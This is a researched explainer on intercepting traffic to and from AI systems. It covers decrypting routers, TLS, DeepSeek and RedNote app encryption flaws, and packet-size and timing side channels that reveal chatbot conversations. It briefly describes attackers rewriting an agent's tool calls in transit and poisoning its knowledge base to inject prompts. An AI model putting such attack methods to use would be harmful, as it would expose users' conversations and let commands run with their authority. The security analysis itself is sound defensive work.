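# Interception of communications with AI systems: encryption, protocols, and what an eavesdropper or middleman can learn or change

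## How messages travel in an AI system, and who can reach them

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant usually runs on many machines connected by networks. A program on the user's laptop holds the conversation, the language model runs on specialised processors in a data centre, and other companies' services may sit between the two. Prompts, replies, commands, passwords and sometimes the model itself cross these networks as messages. Interception means someone other than the sender and intended recipient reads those messages or changes them on the way.

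The usual protection is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the holder of the right key can read it. Providers advertise it to their users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that it automatically encrypts users' data in transit and in storage. Whether encryption stops everyone else from reading or altering messages, as many people assume, depends on the route between the user and the model, which has more stops than most users would guess.

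### One request, link by link

A coding agent is a program through which a language model works on a developer's files, mostly by running commands. OpenAI's Codex CLI is a useful example because Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, published long extracts of the messages it sends. In Bolin's example, the developer types one sentence asking for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. Codex adds standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may use (including a shell, which runs commands on the developer's machine), a description of the folders where the agent may write, and the path of the folder where it is working. That path includes Bolin's user name, so the message contains personal data that the developer didn't type. Codex sends the message as an ordinary web request, with an authorisation header that normally holds an API key, a secret string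 that gives whoever holds it access to a service.

Developers can configure Codex to send requests to any address that supports the same interface, and many enter the address of a router, a service that decrypts requests to a model and forwards them to a model provider. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) gives the ordinary reasons for using one, such as managing keys in one place, switching between models, saving money and having a fallback. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how the router checks the customer's key, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key and sends the request on.

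So different keys travel on the two links. A thief who copies the customer's key can spend that customer's allowance with the router. The provider's key may be worth more, since the account behind it can serve many customers. Thieves do use such keys: Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, report that a single leaked OpenAI key generated 100 million tokens on the model GPT-5.4. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step.)

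Inside the provider's systems, the request also passes from one server to another. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* distinguishes an API server, which turns the prompt into tokens, from an inference server, which runs the model. Both need the text in readable form while they work on it. NVIDIA, which sells the processors (GPUs) that most large models run on, also publishes Dynamo, a program that spreads requests across GPUs. According to *TLS*, a page of Dynamo's documentation, users' prompts travel from the front end to the GPU workers and the model's output travels back, and neither path is encrypted unless the operator switches encryption on.

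A large model may also need several machines, which exchange data with each other. According to *Security*, a guide for vLLM, a popular program for running models, this data includes the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has processed so far. The guide says the links between machines are insecure by default and advises operators to isolate the network.

The most valuable data in the data centre is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They must travel from storage to the inference server. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the weights are encrypted on the way, and the server receives the decryption key only after the hardware has proved which software it is running. Anthropic points out that, of the servers that handle a request, only the inference server receives weights. Someone who taps a customer's connection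 can therefore take conversations and keys, but not the model.

The reply comes back in small pieces while the model is still generating it, a practice called streaming. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, divide a reply into the prose that the developer reads and the structured fields that the agent's software executes. These fields contain the tool calls, and they alone determine what the agent does next. In Bolin's example, the model returns a call to run `cat README.md`, a harmless command that prints the file's contents, and Codex runs it. But Xie and colleagues observe that a coding agent's tool calls have the same authority as the developer, so whoever can change those calls can do roughly what the machine's owner can do on it.

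The last link runs from the agent to its tools. Some tools, such as a command that prints a file, don't use a network. Others run on distant servers, which agents often reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for messages between AI agents and external tools. Agents also open minor connections. For example, Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sends a site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check before it fetches a web page.

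When a tool returns output, Codex adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again, including every earlier message, tool call and result. Bolin explains that if each request is complete in itself, the provider doesn't need to store anything between requests, which suits customers who want no data retained. But an interceptor who reads a single request late in a session also gets most of what came before it, though not always all, because Codex shortens very long histories. Even a router can't read the model's detailed reasoning, which travels next to a readable summary in a separately encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can open.

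| Link | What it carries | What a thief gains | What a forger gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to router | Prompts, source code, file contents, tool results, the customer's API key | The working session, and use of the customer's account | A say in what the model works on |
| Router to provider | The same content with the provider's API key | The session, and use of an account that may serve many people | The same, at the account holder's expense |
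| Front end to GPUs, and between GPU machines | Prompts, output, KV cache; weights on their way from storage | Many customers' conversations; a working copy of the model | Wrong answers for many customers, or a model with altered behaviour |
| Provider back to agent | Prose, file edits, tool calls | Answers and generated code | Commands that run with the developer's authority |
| Agent to remote tool | Instructions, results, access tokens for the connected service | The data in that service, and a way into it | False results for the model to rely on, or unwanted actions in the service |

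### Four positions for an attacker

What an attacker can do with any of this depends on where they stand.

A passive observer can record the traffic on a link but does not change it. Wi-Fi operators, internet providers and anyone with a tap on a cable are in this position. The observer can read everything on an unencrypted link, but can see only addresses, sizes and times on an encrypted one.

An unauthorised man-in-the-middle gets between two parties without their consent and can read, change, drop or insert messages. If the parties encrypt their messages, the attacker must do more than get between them. Luo and colleagues name the remaining options: breaking the cipher, forging a certificate (the server's proof of identity) or hijacking the routes that traffic takes across the internet.

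A router authorised to decrypt messages has the same powers without having to break any protection, because the customer chose to connect to it. Liu and colleagues write that routers can read every message passing through them in plaintext, and that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the customer and the model that would expose a change. They also caught a few routers abusing this access. Most of the routers they tested did not inject code, and a router can be honest, but the customer has to rely on the operator's conduct. Xie and colleagues write that the agent cannot determine from outside whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

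The fourth position is a compromised endpoint, where the attacker controls a machine that normally handles the messages in readable form, such as the developer's laptop or a server at the provider. Encryption in transit doesn't protect against this attacker, who reads the text before encryption or after decryption. On a laptop, the attacker may not need to wait for traffic, because Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's disk in plaintext, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic.

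One attacker can hold more than one of these positions. Someone who breaks into the server of an honestly run router has compromised an endpoint, and can then do whatever the router could do to the messages of every customer who connects to it.

### How TLS protects a connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) defends against the first two attackers. It secures web traffic in HTTPS, and AI services use it for the same purpose. The current version is 1.3, though some software also accepts the older TLS 1.2. The specification for 1.3 got a new edition in July 2026, which the RFC Editor announced in *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026); the changes are small and the version number stays the same. In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, Rescorla bases the design on the assumption that an attacker completely controls the network between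 the two parties, and asks what security can still hold.

**Key agreement.** The two machines first need to agree on a secret, even though an attacker can see every message they exchange. The classic method is Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both sides use a public prime number *p* and a public base *g*. The client picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g^a* is divided by *p*. The server picks a secret number *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, mod *p*, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*.

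For example, if *p* = 29 and *g* = 2, a client with the secret 5 sends 3, because 2^5 is 32, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 29. A server with the secret 9 sends 19. The client computes 19^5 mod 29, the server computes 3^9 mod 29, and both get 21. An observer who has seen 29, 2, 3 and 19 still has to work out one of the secret exponents to get 21. That takes a minute with numbers this small, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do it in a practical amount of time with the much larger numbers used in real connections. TLS also allows a variant that replaces these remainders with points on an elliptic curve.

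In TLS 1.3 this takes one message each way. The client's opening message contains its half of the exchange, a random value, and a list of the protocol versions and ciphers it supports. The server answers with its choices and its own half. Everything after that is encrypted.

**Certificate check.** At this point the client shares a secret with another party but has not verified that party's identity. A man-in-the-middle could have answered in the server's place, agreed on one key with the client and another with the real server, and begun relaying messages between them. To rule this out, the server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as the address of a provider's API. The client checks the authority's digital signature against a list of authorities it already trusts, and checks that the name is the one it meant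 to reach.

A certificate is public, so an impostor could send a copy of the real one. The server must therefore also sign the handshake so far, using the private key that matches the certificate. This signature covers both halves of the key exchange, so an impostor who substituted a different half would need a new signature, which they couldn't make without the private key. Each side finishes with a check value computed over the whole handshake, which exposes any tampering with the earlier messages, including attempts to force weaker settings.

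All this depends on the client checking the certificate. Under TLS, the application decides how to interpret a certificate, and if it accepts every certificate, the connection has, in Rescorla's words, "no protection against an active man-in-the-middle attack".

Usually only the server proves its identity this way, because TLS makes client authentication optional. API customers generally identify themselves by sending an API key after the encrypted connection is set up. Anyone who copies the key can therefore pose as the customer, since the service has no other way to tell them apart.

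**Authenticated encryption.** The machines now derive working keys from the shared secret and split the conversation into records. They encrypt each record with a method that also produces a tag, a short value that depends on the key and every bit of the content. If anyone changes a bit, the tag no longer matches, and the receiver rejects the record and ends the connection. The tag also depends on the record's sequence number, so the same thing happens if an attacker repeats an old record or swaps two of them.

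The result is three guarantees. Authenticity means that the client is talking to the server named in the certificate. Confidentiality means that only the two ends of the connection can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can modify the data on the way without being detected. Delivery is not guaranteed, because an attacker who controls the network can always cut the connection.

TLS provides strong guarantees, but they stop at two places. The first is the machine that decrypts the traffic. TLS protects a connection between two endpoints, and when a developer uses a router, the router is the endpoint. It ends the developer's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider. Even if both sessions have valid certificates and no data is altered in transit, the whole conversation is unencrypted on the router. The certificate confirms that the developer has reached the router, but not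 what the router forwards.

The other is the length and timing of the packets, which TLS does not hide. A reply streamed in small pieces gives an eavesdropper many of both to measure. Applications can add padding to obscure the lengths, but TLS does not add it automatically.

TLS 1.3's standard certificate-based handshake also provides forward secrecy, so someone who later steals a server's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt sessions recorded earlier.

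### Leaks, injected prompts and copied models

News reports and product pages often treat interception and other ways of losing data or control as the same thing, though they require different defences.

A database leak exposes stored records, whereas an interceptor gets only the traffic that passes while they are in place. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which flaws in ChatGPT's open-source software dependencies exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. This did not require intercepting a connection, and better encryption of connections would not have prevented it. How much a leak can expose depends on how long the provider keeps data. For Claude Code, Anthropic gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers, and five years for consumers who let the company train on their data. Negotiating zero retention therefore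 removes much of the risk from a database leak but does not protect against interception.

Prompt injection is hostile text that a model reads as an instruction. The attacker does not need to intercept any traffic. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), which tested its methods on eighteen language models, describes an attack in which someone tampers with a document in the agent's knowledge base and waits for the agent to process it. Every message then arrives as sent, and the harmful command comes from the model itself. Luo and colleagues stress that a middleman who rewrites a reply does not have to persuade the model of anything. The change comes after the model has finished, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests cannot prevent it. An attacker who can alter a tool's results in transit can also combine the two methods by writing an injected prompt into those results.

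Model extraction means copying a model by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Encryption does not stop this, because the person doing it is a customer with a legitimate encrypted connection to the provider. The result is an imitation of the model's behaviour, whereas stealing the weights in transit would yield the original model. Providers look for extraction in patterns of use, such as very many accounts asking systematic questions.

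### The argument from encryption

Encrypting a connection does not by itself make an exchange private and unaltered, because the connection is only one link and the exchange covers the whole route. The common argument that it does relies on five further premises, which people usually leave unstated.

The first premise is that every link is well encrypted, including the links behind the provider's public endpoint and those between an agent and its tools, as well as the one that the user's own software can check.

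Premise 2: Ciphertext reveals nothing. Someone who records the encrypted traffic, and never breaks it, learns nothing of substance about the conversation.

The third premise is that every machine that decrypts the messages is one the user meant to trust with them.

Premise 4 is that messages arrive unaltered, so the model receives the prompt the user's software composed, and the agent acts on the reply the model produced.

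Premise 5 is that no outsider obtains the keys that protect the traffic or the private keys behind the certificates, either during the exchange or later, when those keys might be used to decrypt a recording of it.

Privacy depends on the first three premises and the fifth. The claim that nothing has been altered depends on the fourth, which seems to just restate that claim. People seldom defend the fourth premise separately. Instead, they assume that the integrity guarantee of TLS, which covers a single connection, applies to the whole route. If any of the five premises is false for some system, encryption is no longer a reason to believe that nobody has read or changed the traffic there, but this does not show that anyone has.

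## Traffic sent in the clear or under weak encryption

An app can fail to protect its traffic in four ways. It may send data over plain HTTP, which anyone on the route can read and change. It may use an obsolete cipher, which an eavesdropper can attack given enough traffic. It may use a sound cipher but handle the key so carelessly that others can obtain it. Or it may use TLS without checking the server's certificate, so it could encrypt its messages to an impostor. Researchers have found all four problems in popular phone apps, including some AI apps.

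### The DeepSeek iPhone app

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its chatbot app in January 2025, and the app quickly topped Apple's download chart. NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, ran the iPhone version on real devices. It published its findings on 6 February and urged companies and government agencies to remove the app.

One finding was that DeepSeek had turned off App Transport Security, the part of Apple's iOS that stops apps from opening plain HTTP connections, for its whole app. Developers can instead make an exception for a particular address. With the protection off, connections to https addresses still use TLS, but iOS no longer blocks connections to plain HTTP addresses in the app, whether they come from DeepSeek's own code or a supplier's.

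NowSecure lists 28 addresses in the app, two of which begin with http. On first launch, the app requested a configuration file from one of them, and the request exposed the device's language setting, operating system, a "user agent" string describing the device, and an organisation ID that reappeared in later requests. The app then sent a longer profile of the device to the other address, with some of the data compressed and encrypted, and received an encrypted device ID.

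The DeepSeek app sent chats separately, to chat.deepseek.com. NowSecure lists twelve addresses there, including those for logging in, sending a prompt and loading earlier messages, and all twelve use HTTPS. But the technology site BGR reported that the app sent users' chats over an unsecured connection, and the University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) warned that the flaws exposed "any data transmitted or stored" by the app. NowSecure's summary encouraged this reading by listing prompt data among the things at risk. The security researcher HD Moore (2025) more accurately described the flaw as "plain-text HTTP for the registration sequence".

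The app's plain HTTP addresses lead to Shumei, also called NEXTDATA, a company whose code helps apps detect fraud. Citizen Lab's *Network Security Issues in RedNote*, a study of a Chinese social media app published a week after NowSecure's findings, traced the same configuration address to Shumei. BGR also wrote that the unencrypted data went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The app does send device data to ByteDance's cloud service, but the addresses NowSecure lists for that service use HTTPS.

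Citizen Lab's experiments on RedNote show why an unprotected configuration file can matter more than the few details in the request for it. Shumei's file lists which files on the phone the app should search and which text patterns it should look for, in order to detect tampering with the phone. The app then reports any matches. Citizen Lab's researchers acted as a man-in-the-middle and rewrote the list. They couldn't decrypt the app's report, but it grew longer with every match, so they could tell from its length how many patterns had matched. With 65,536 carefully chosen patterns, they read a number out of a system file on a test phone, and they concluded that an attacker could adapt the method to any file that RedNote had permission to read.

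The attack worked on the Android versions of RedNote from the company's website and from Xiaomi's app store, but not on the Google Play or iPhone versions. NowSecure did not report a comparable attack on DeepSeek's iPhone app, and the attack's failure on RedNote's iPhone version is a reason to doubt that one would work.

DeepSeek's use of plain HTTP mainly helps eavesdroppers along the route, such as a Wi-Fi operator, an internet provider or someone who has broken into the provider's network. It matters less for access by the Chinese government, the focus of much of the alarm about DeepSeek, because the company's servers receive the chats however well the app encrypts them. As an example of an intruder in a provider's network, NowSecure gives Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that breached American internet providers in 2024. Western governments can benefit too. Citizen Lab notes, citing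 documents that Edward Snowden leaked, that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance has used similar flaws in Chinese apps to watch their users.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek has fixed the app. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, asked DeepSeek and Apple for comment and promised to add any substantive reply, but its story still had none in December 2026. NowSecure's report doesn't mention a fix either. It describes the app as of February 2025, and later versions may behave differently.

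### An old cipher and a shared key

DeepSeek's app also encrypted some data with Triple DES (3DES), an old cipher that cryptographers advise against using. NowSecure found this in a function called "saveUser", which handled a user ID that the app had generated. The function belongs to a service for local settings, so the cipher may only have protected data stored on the phone. NowSecure reported no evidence that the app relied on 3DES to protect chats.

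The main weakness of 3DES is its small block size. It encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, so there are only 2^64 possible encrypted blocks, and under a single key some will eventually repeat. Among *n* blocks there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^64, so the expected number of matches is about *n*²/2^65. After 2^32 blocks, or 32 GiB of data, this number is one half, which means a roughly 39% chance of at least one match.

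A match reveals something about the original text. In the usual way of linking blocks, called cipher block chaining (CBC), the software combines each block of text with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The combining operation is XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the encrypted blocks *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ are equal, the inputs to the cipher must also have been equal:

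*P*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁ = *P*ⱼ ⊕ *C*ⱼ₋₁, and so *P*ᵢ ⊕ *P*ⱼ = *C*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *C*ⱼ₋₁

The eavesdropper can see both encrypted blocks on the right, and so learns the XOR of two blocks of plaintext. If they know one of those, perhaps because it is a standard header, they can work out the other. AES, the modern replacement, uses 128-bit blocks, which raises the threshold from 32 GiB to 2^68 bytes, more than eight billion times as much.

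A busy connection that stays open for days can realistically carry 32 GiB of traffic, but encrypting a user ID wouldn't realistically produce that much. If the ID fills 32 bytes, the app would have to encrypt it about a billion times before a repeat of this kind became likely.

The key was a much bigger problem because DeepSeek's developers had written it into the app, so every copy contained the same one. Anyone could download the app, extract the key, as NowSecure did with free tools, and then decrypt the first block from any user without waiting for a repeat or doing any cryptanalysis. NowSecure left the key out of its report until the developer had dealt with the problem, but publishing it would only have saved other people the work of extracting it.

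A better cipher would not have helped. Shumei's configuration file for RedNote has an outer layer encrypted with DES, the even weaker predecessor of 3DES, and inside it a list encrypted with AES. Both keys can be worked out from the app, so Citizen Lab decrypted the AES layer as easily as the DES one. The usual remedy is to use TLS to set up a new key for each connection, so that the app contains no shared secret to find.

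NowSecure also found that DeepSeek's app reused its initialisation vector, a value that software mixes into the first block so that the same text encrypts differently each time. The app supplied no value, which in practice means a string of zeros. With the same key and vector, a given user ID always produces the same encrypted string. Someone who sees the string twice can tell that it belongs to the same user, even without the key, and anyone with the key can recover the ID. Two texts that begin alike also produce the same encrypted blocks until the first block that differs.

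### Certificate checks and pinning

An app that uses TLS with modern ciphers and fresh keys is still open to interception if it skips the certificate check. It needs to check the name on the certificate as well as who issued it, because anyone can get a genuine certificate for their own website. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found that neither check works in the phone app for robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, because the function responsible returns "true" whatever it receives. An attacker on the network can therefore present any certificate and read or change the app's traffic to Unitree's cloud, including access tokens and device identifiers, while the app treats the connection as secure.

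RedNote had the same flaw. Citizen Lab had told MobTech, which supplies analytics code for apps, that its code sent details of users' devices under weak encryption. By January 2025 MobTech had moved this traffic to TLS in most versions of RedNote, but the app did not check the certificates. Someone who only recorded the traffic could no longer read it, but a man-in-the-middle still could by presenting a homemade certificate.

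Some apps add certificate pinning to the standard checks. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pinned app as one that accepts only a specific certificate. An ordinary app accepts a certificate from any authority on the phone's list, so one careless or dishonest authority can let an impostor through. An employer or attacker who controls the phone can also add their own authority to the list. A pinned app rejects the impostor's certificate in both cases because it isn't the one the app expects.

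A pinned app stops connecting if the company replaces its certificate without updating the app first. Pinning also blocks people with good reasons to inspect its traffic, such as researchers who want to know what the app sends. And it can't stop a determined person who controls the phone, since they can alter the app. Georgiou and colleagues did this with a tool that repackages an app to trust their own certificate authority.

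### Measurements of AI apps

Georgiou and colleagues studied 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching, many of them built around chatbots. They captured traffic in July and August 2026 and could fully use 20 of the apps. They decrypted the traffic of eight but could not decrypt that of the other twelve. Pinning protected some of those twelve, and code that detects tampering protected at least one, Wysa. An app whose traffic they decrypted may still be well protected on the network, because the researchers had the phone and could modify the apps, which an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi cannot do. They could still see which servers the other twelve apps contacted, because phones often send server names unencrypted.

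To trace what users type, the researchers entered a marked phrase into the chatbots. In the five apps where they could both enter the phrase and decrypt the traffic, it went to the app's own servers, as expected.

Georgiou and colleagues found a more serious problem in Rocky, a life-coaching chatbot. Rocky sends the text of each coaching message to Polly, Amazon's speech service, to turn it into audio. They write that Rocky sends this text "in cleartext", but the address they give for Polly starts with https. They probably mean that they could read the text once they had got past TLS, in which case an ordinary eavesdropper could not read it.

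Rocky signs its requests to Amazon with a permanent access key, and every copy of the app contains it. Anyone who extracts the key can make requests as Rocky, at least to the speech service. The researchers did not use the key, so no one has publicly established what else it gives access to. They told the company on 15 November 2026, but it was not among the three developers that had replied by 19 November. An automated scanner had given the app the joint-highest security score of the 25 apps.

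Scanners also raise false alarms. Wairimu and Iwaya (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots*, tested 16 Android health chatbots with the same scanner and could run 13 of them. Three failed its test for unencrypted traffic, but the researchers checked the traffic by hand and found that all three, like the other apps they ran, sent their data over HTTPS. Seven of the 13 crashed often, however, so their testing may have missed some connections.

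These apps' settings suggested weaker protection than their traffic showed. Four of the 16 permitted unencrypted connections, but that does not mean they made any, and in two cases the exception mainly covered addresses that developers use for testing. One app permitted plain HTTP to its own main server, which would expose health data if the app ever used it. The scanner also flagged weak cipher use in several apps, including two that encrypt each block separately, so that identical blocks of text look identical when encrypted. Wairimu and Iwaya do not say what data these apps encrypted this way.

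Neither study found a chatbot sending conversations over plain HTTP, nor did NowSecure. This is decent evidence that the main connection, from a chat app to its own server, is usually encrypted. But the samples are small, and secondary connections for analytics, fraud checks and configuration have a worse record. Developers often get the code for these connections from suppliers and may not know what it sends.

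How often encryption fails also depends on where an app comes from. Citizen Lab's *WireWatch* (2025), a project with Princeton researchers, examined popular Android apps and found that many Chinese ones use home-made protocols instead of TLS. According to CyberInsider, it covered 1,699 apps and found non-standard encryption in 47.6% of those from Xiaomi's store and 3.5% of those from Google Play. Eavesdroppers could decrypt eight of the nine main families of home-made protocols. These figures are not specific to AI apps, but an AI company that uses the same suppliers' code may inherit its weaknesses, as DeepSeek did with Shumei's.

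Toys are harder to assess. The security firm 7ASecurity audited ten popular internet-connected toys for the Mozilla Foundation (2025) and found widespread weaknesses that could let people spy on families or change what children hear. But one of the largest known leaks from an AI toy came from an exposed web console, not from interception. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) describes how Bondu, which makes a talking plush toy, left about 50,000 conversations accessible to anyone with a Gmail account.

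Websites can also pass on the content of conversations. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found AI chat sites sending conversation titles, and sometimes users' exact prompts, to outside tracking companies. This was often accidental, because the site put a summary of the conversation in the page's title and the tracking code collects page titles by default. Encrypting the connection to the tracking company keeps eavesdroppers out, but the company still receives the text.

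## What encrypted traffic reveals through packet sizes and timing

Ciphertext often reveals something about a conversation with an AI service, contrary to the second premise of the argument from encryption. TLS leaves packet lengths and arrival times visible, and a passive observer can use them to make inferences about the conversation. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel. How much it reveals varies a lot between services, and the best-known estimate, from two Microsoft researchers in 2025, is much less certain than it looks.

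### How token lengths appear on the wire

The ciphers in modern TLS turn each byte of text into one byte of ciphertext, then add a fixed amount for things such as the tag that exposes tampering. Unless the application adds padding,

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

where *C* is a constant. An observer who knows *C* can subtract it and get the exact length of the text. (The attack on RedNote's encrypted report worked because of the same fact.) If a chatbot sends its whole reply at once, the observer gets one number. If it streams the reply token by token, the observer gets a number for every token.

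*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that begins "I need more details about your rash". With the full stop, this makes eight tokens, most of which include the space before the word. If each packet also carried the 102 bytes of overhead that *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured in DeepSeek's chatbot, an observer would see the sizes in the bottom row.

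| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with the space | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 103 | 107 | 107 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 107 | 103 |

Some services repeated the whole reply so far in every message, as ChatGPT's website did when Weiss and colleagues studied it. Each message was therefore longer than the last by the length of the new token.

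### From token lengths to sentences

Many different sentences have the same sequence of token lengths. Weiss and colleagues count 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence missing one of each has about 796,000 possible completions. But most of those make little sense in context, and language models are good at predicting which words fit.

The researchers therefore trained language models to translate token lengths into text. Their software first splits the sequence at each one-character token, which is almost always a punctuation mark. One model predicts the opening segment of the reply, and another predicts each later segment using the previous prediction as context. They trained both models on replies from GPT-4, which tends to open its answers with stock phrases. In the paper's illustration, the attack recovers the reply about the rash correctly except that it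 turns "more details" into "some details" and "look like" into "feel like", because the swapped words have equal lengths.

In a test on 10,000 replies, the attack reconstructed 27% of opening segments almost word for word and identified the topic of 53%. These figures apply only to opening segments, although the paper's abstract and later papers present them as shares of replies. The threshold for identifying the topic was also low: a similarity score of 0.5, which the researchers chose after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the originals. A guess that alcohol harms "sleep patterns" counted as a success when the reply was about "liver function". But even a rough guess can be revealing, because the opening segment often restates the user's question. The researchers also ran the attack on captured traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to show that it worked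 outside the test set.

Providers responded quickly. Cloudflare, which runs AI models, added random padding to its streamed replies in March 2024, and others changed how they send tokens.

### Timing leaks from faster generation

Packet timing can still reveal information when packet lengths are hidden. A language model normally takes about as long to generate an easy token as a hard one, but providers have ways to speed up the easy ones. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. Predictable text therefore arrives in quick bursts and surprising text more slowly, so the pattern of delays depends on the content.

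In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found that GPT-4's speed came to depend on the difficulty of the question as OpenAI optimised the model. The June 2023 version answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, while the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy ones. Carlini and Nasr then tried to tell from timing alone whether a user had asked for the first 50 numbers in order or for 50 random ones. On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model they tested, they were right 94.7% of the time.

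The attack at first did barely better than guessing on Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so a packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. Once Carlini and Nasr corrected for the grouping, they could tell the two requests apart every time.

An observer rarely knows that a user will send one of two particular messages. In a more realistic test on ChatGPT's website, Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes as well as timing to tell medical questions from programming questions. They were right about 80% of the time after a single message, compared with 50% for guessing. About half the time, they also correctly identified which of ten languages a reply was in. These leaks are much weaker than in the two-message case. Attacks can also stop working over time. Within about a month, the attack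 on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model, though the attack on Claude kept working.

Carlini and Nasr also recovered phone numbers and credit card numbers from prompts to open models. To do this, an attacker must add text to the victim's prompts and make the victim's software send them repeatedly, which a passive observer can't do.

Later work found that speculative decoding leaks even more when the observer counts how many tokens arrive at each step. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* reports how accurately an observer could identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a setting that makes replies vary a lot, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. Schneier on Security reprinted the paper's abstract in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* in February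 2026.

### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, November 2025) examines whether an observer can pick out the users who are asking about one particular sensitive topic. This question is narrower, but it may matter more to a government or an internet provider.

The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, from "Hey, is money laundering illegal?" to questions about international law. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from major providers. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so no two prompts were identical, because a provider may store the answer to a repeated prompt and return it unusually fast. For each reply, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted records and the gaps between them, and discarded the contents.

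The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The third, an adapted version of the small language model BERT, received the sizes and times as if they were words. The researchers tested each classifier with packet sizes alone, timing alone and both together. They held back 20 of the 100 phrasings from training to test the classifiers on new wordings.

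The paper scores these classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. A classifier gives every conversation a score, and the observer flags those above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the observer flags. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target conversations but usually causes more false alarms. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and McDonald and Bar Or put random guessing at 50% in their data.

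The paper's text says that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%. Its results table shows 13 models at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%, so the text seems to have the wrong threshold, though this hardly affects the overall result. Mistral Large scored 100.0%. The scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of nine combinations of classifier and data.

Packet sizes leaked much more than timing in most cases. For Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100.0% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone. Attacks on Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, perhaps because Google sends many tokens at once (about 55 per message for Gemini 1.5 Flash). Attacks on Amazon's Nova models scored lower still, at 71% to 78%, although Nova Pro seemed to send tokens one at a time. The paper does not explain Nova's lower scores.

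### The 10,000-to-1 projection

About half of the conversations in McDonald and Bar Or's dataset were about money laundering, but almost none would be on a real network, so the researchers projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could catch 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. For eight of those models, the attacker could catch half with the same precision. Microsoft wrote on its security blog that this means nearly every conversation the attacker flags would be on the topic, with "no false alarms".

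With so many unrelated conversations, everything depends on how often the classifier flags one of them by mistake. If *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 × *f*)

If the false-alarm rate *f* is exactly zero, precision is 100% whatever the recall. The projected precision is 100% because the classifiers made no false alarms in the test at those thresholds, but the true rate could still be above zero because the test was limited.

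How much the test can establish depends on *n*, the number of unrelated conversations in it. The paper doesn't state *n*, but it can be inferred from the projections. For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among 2,343 conversations, a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions, gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343), or 10.5%. Three other models have exactly the same figure. So *n* was very probably about 2,343, and one misclassified unrelated question was enough to cut the projected precision by nearly 90 percentage points.

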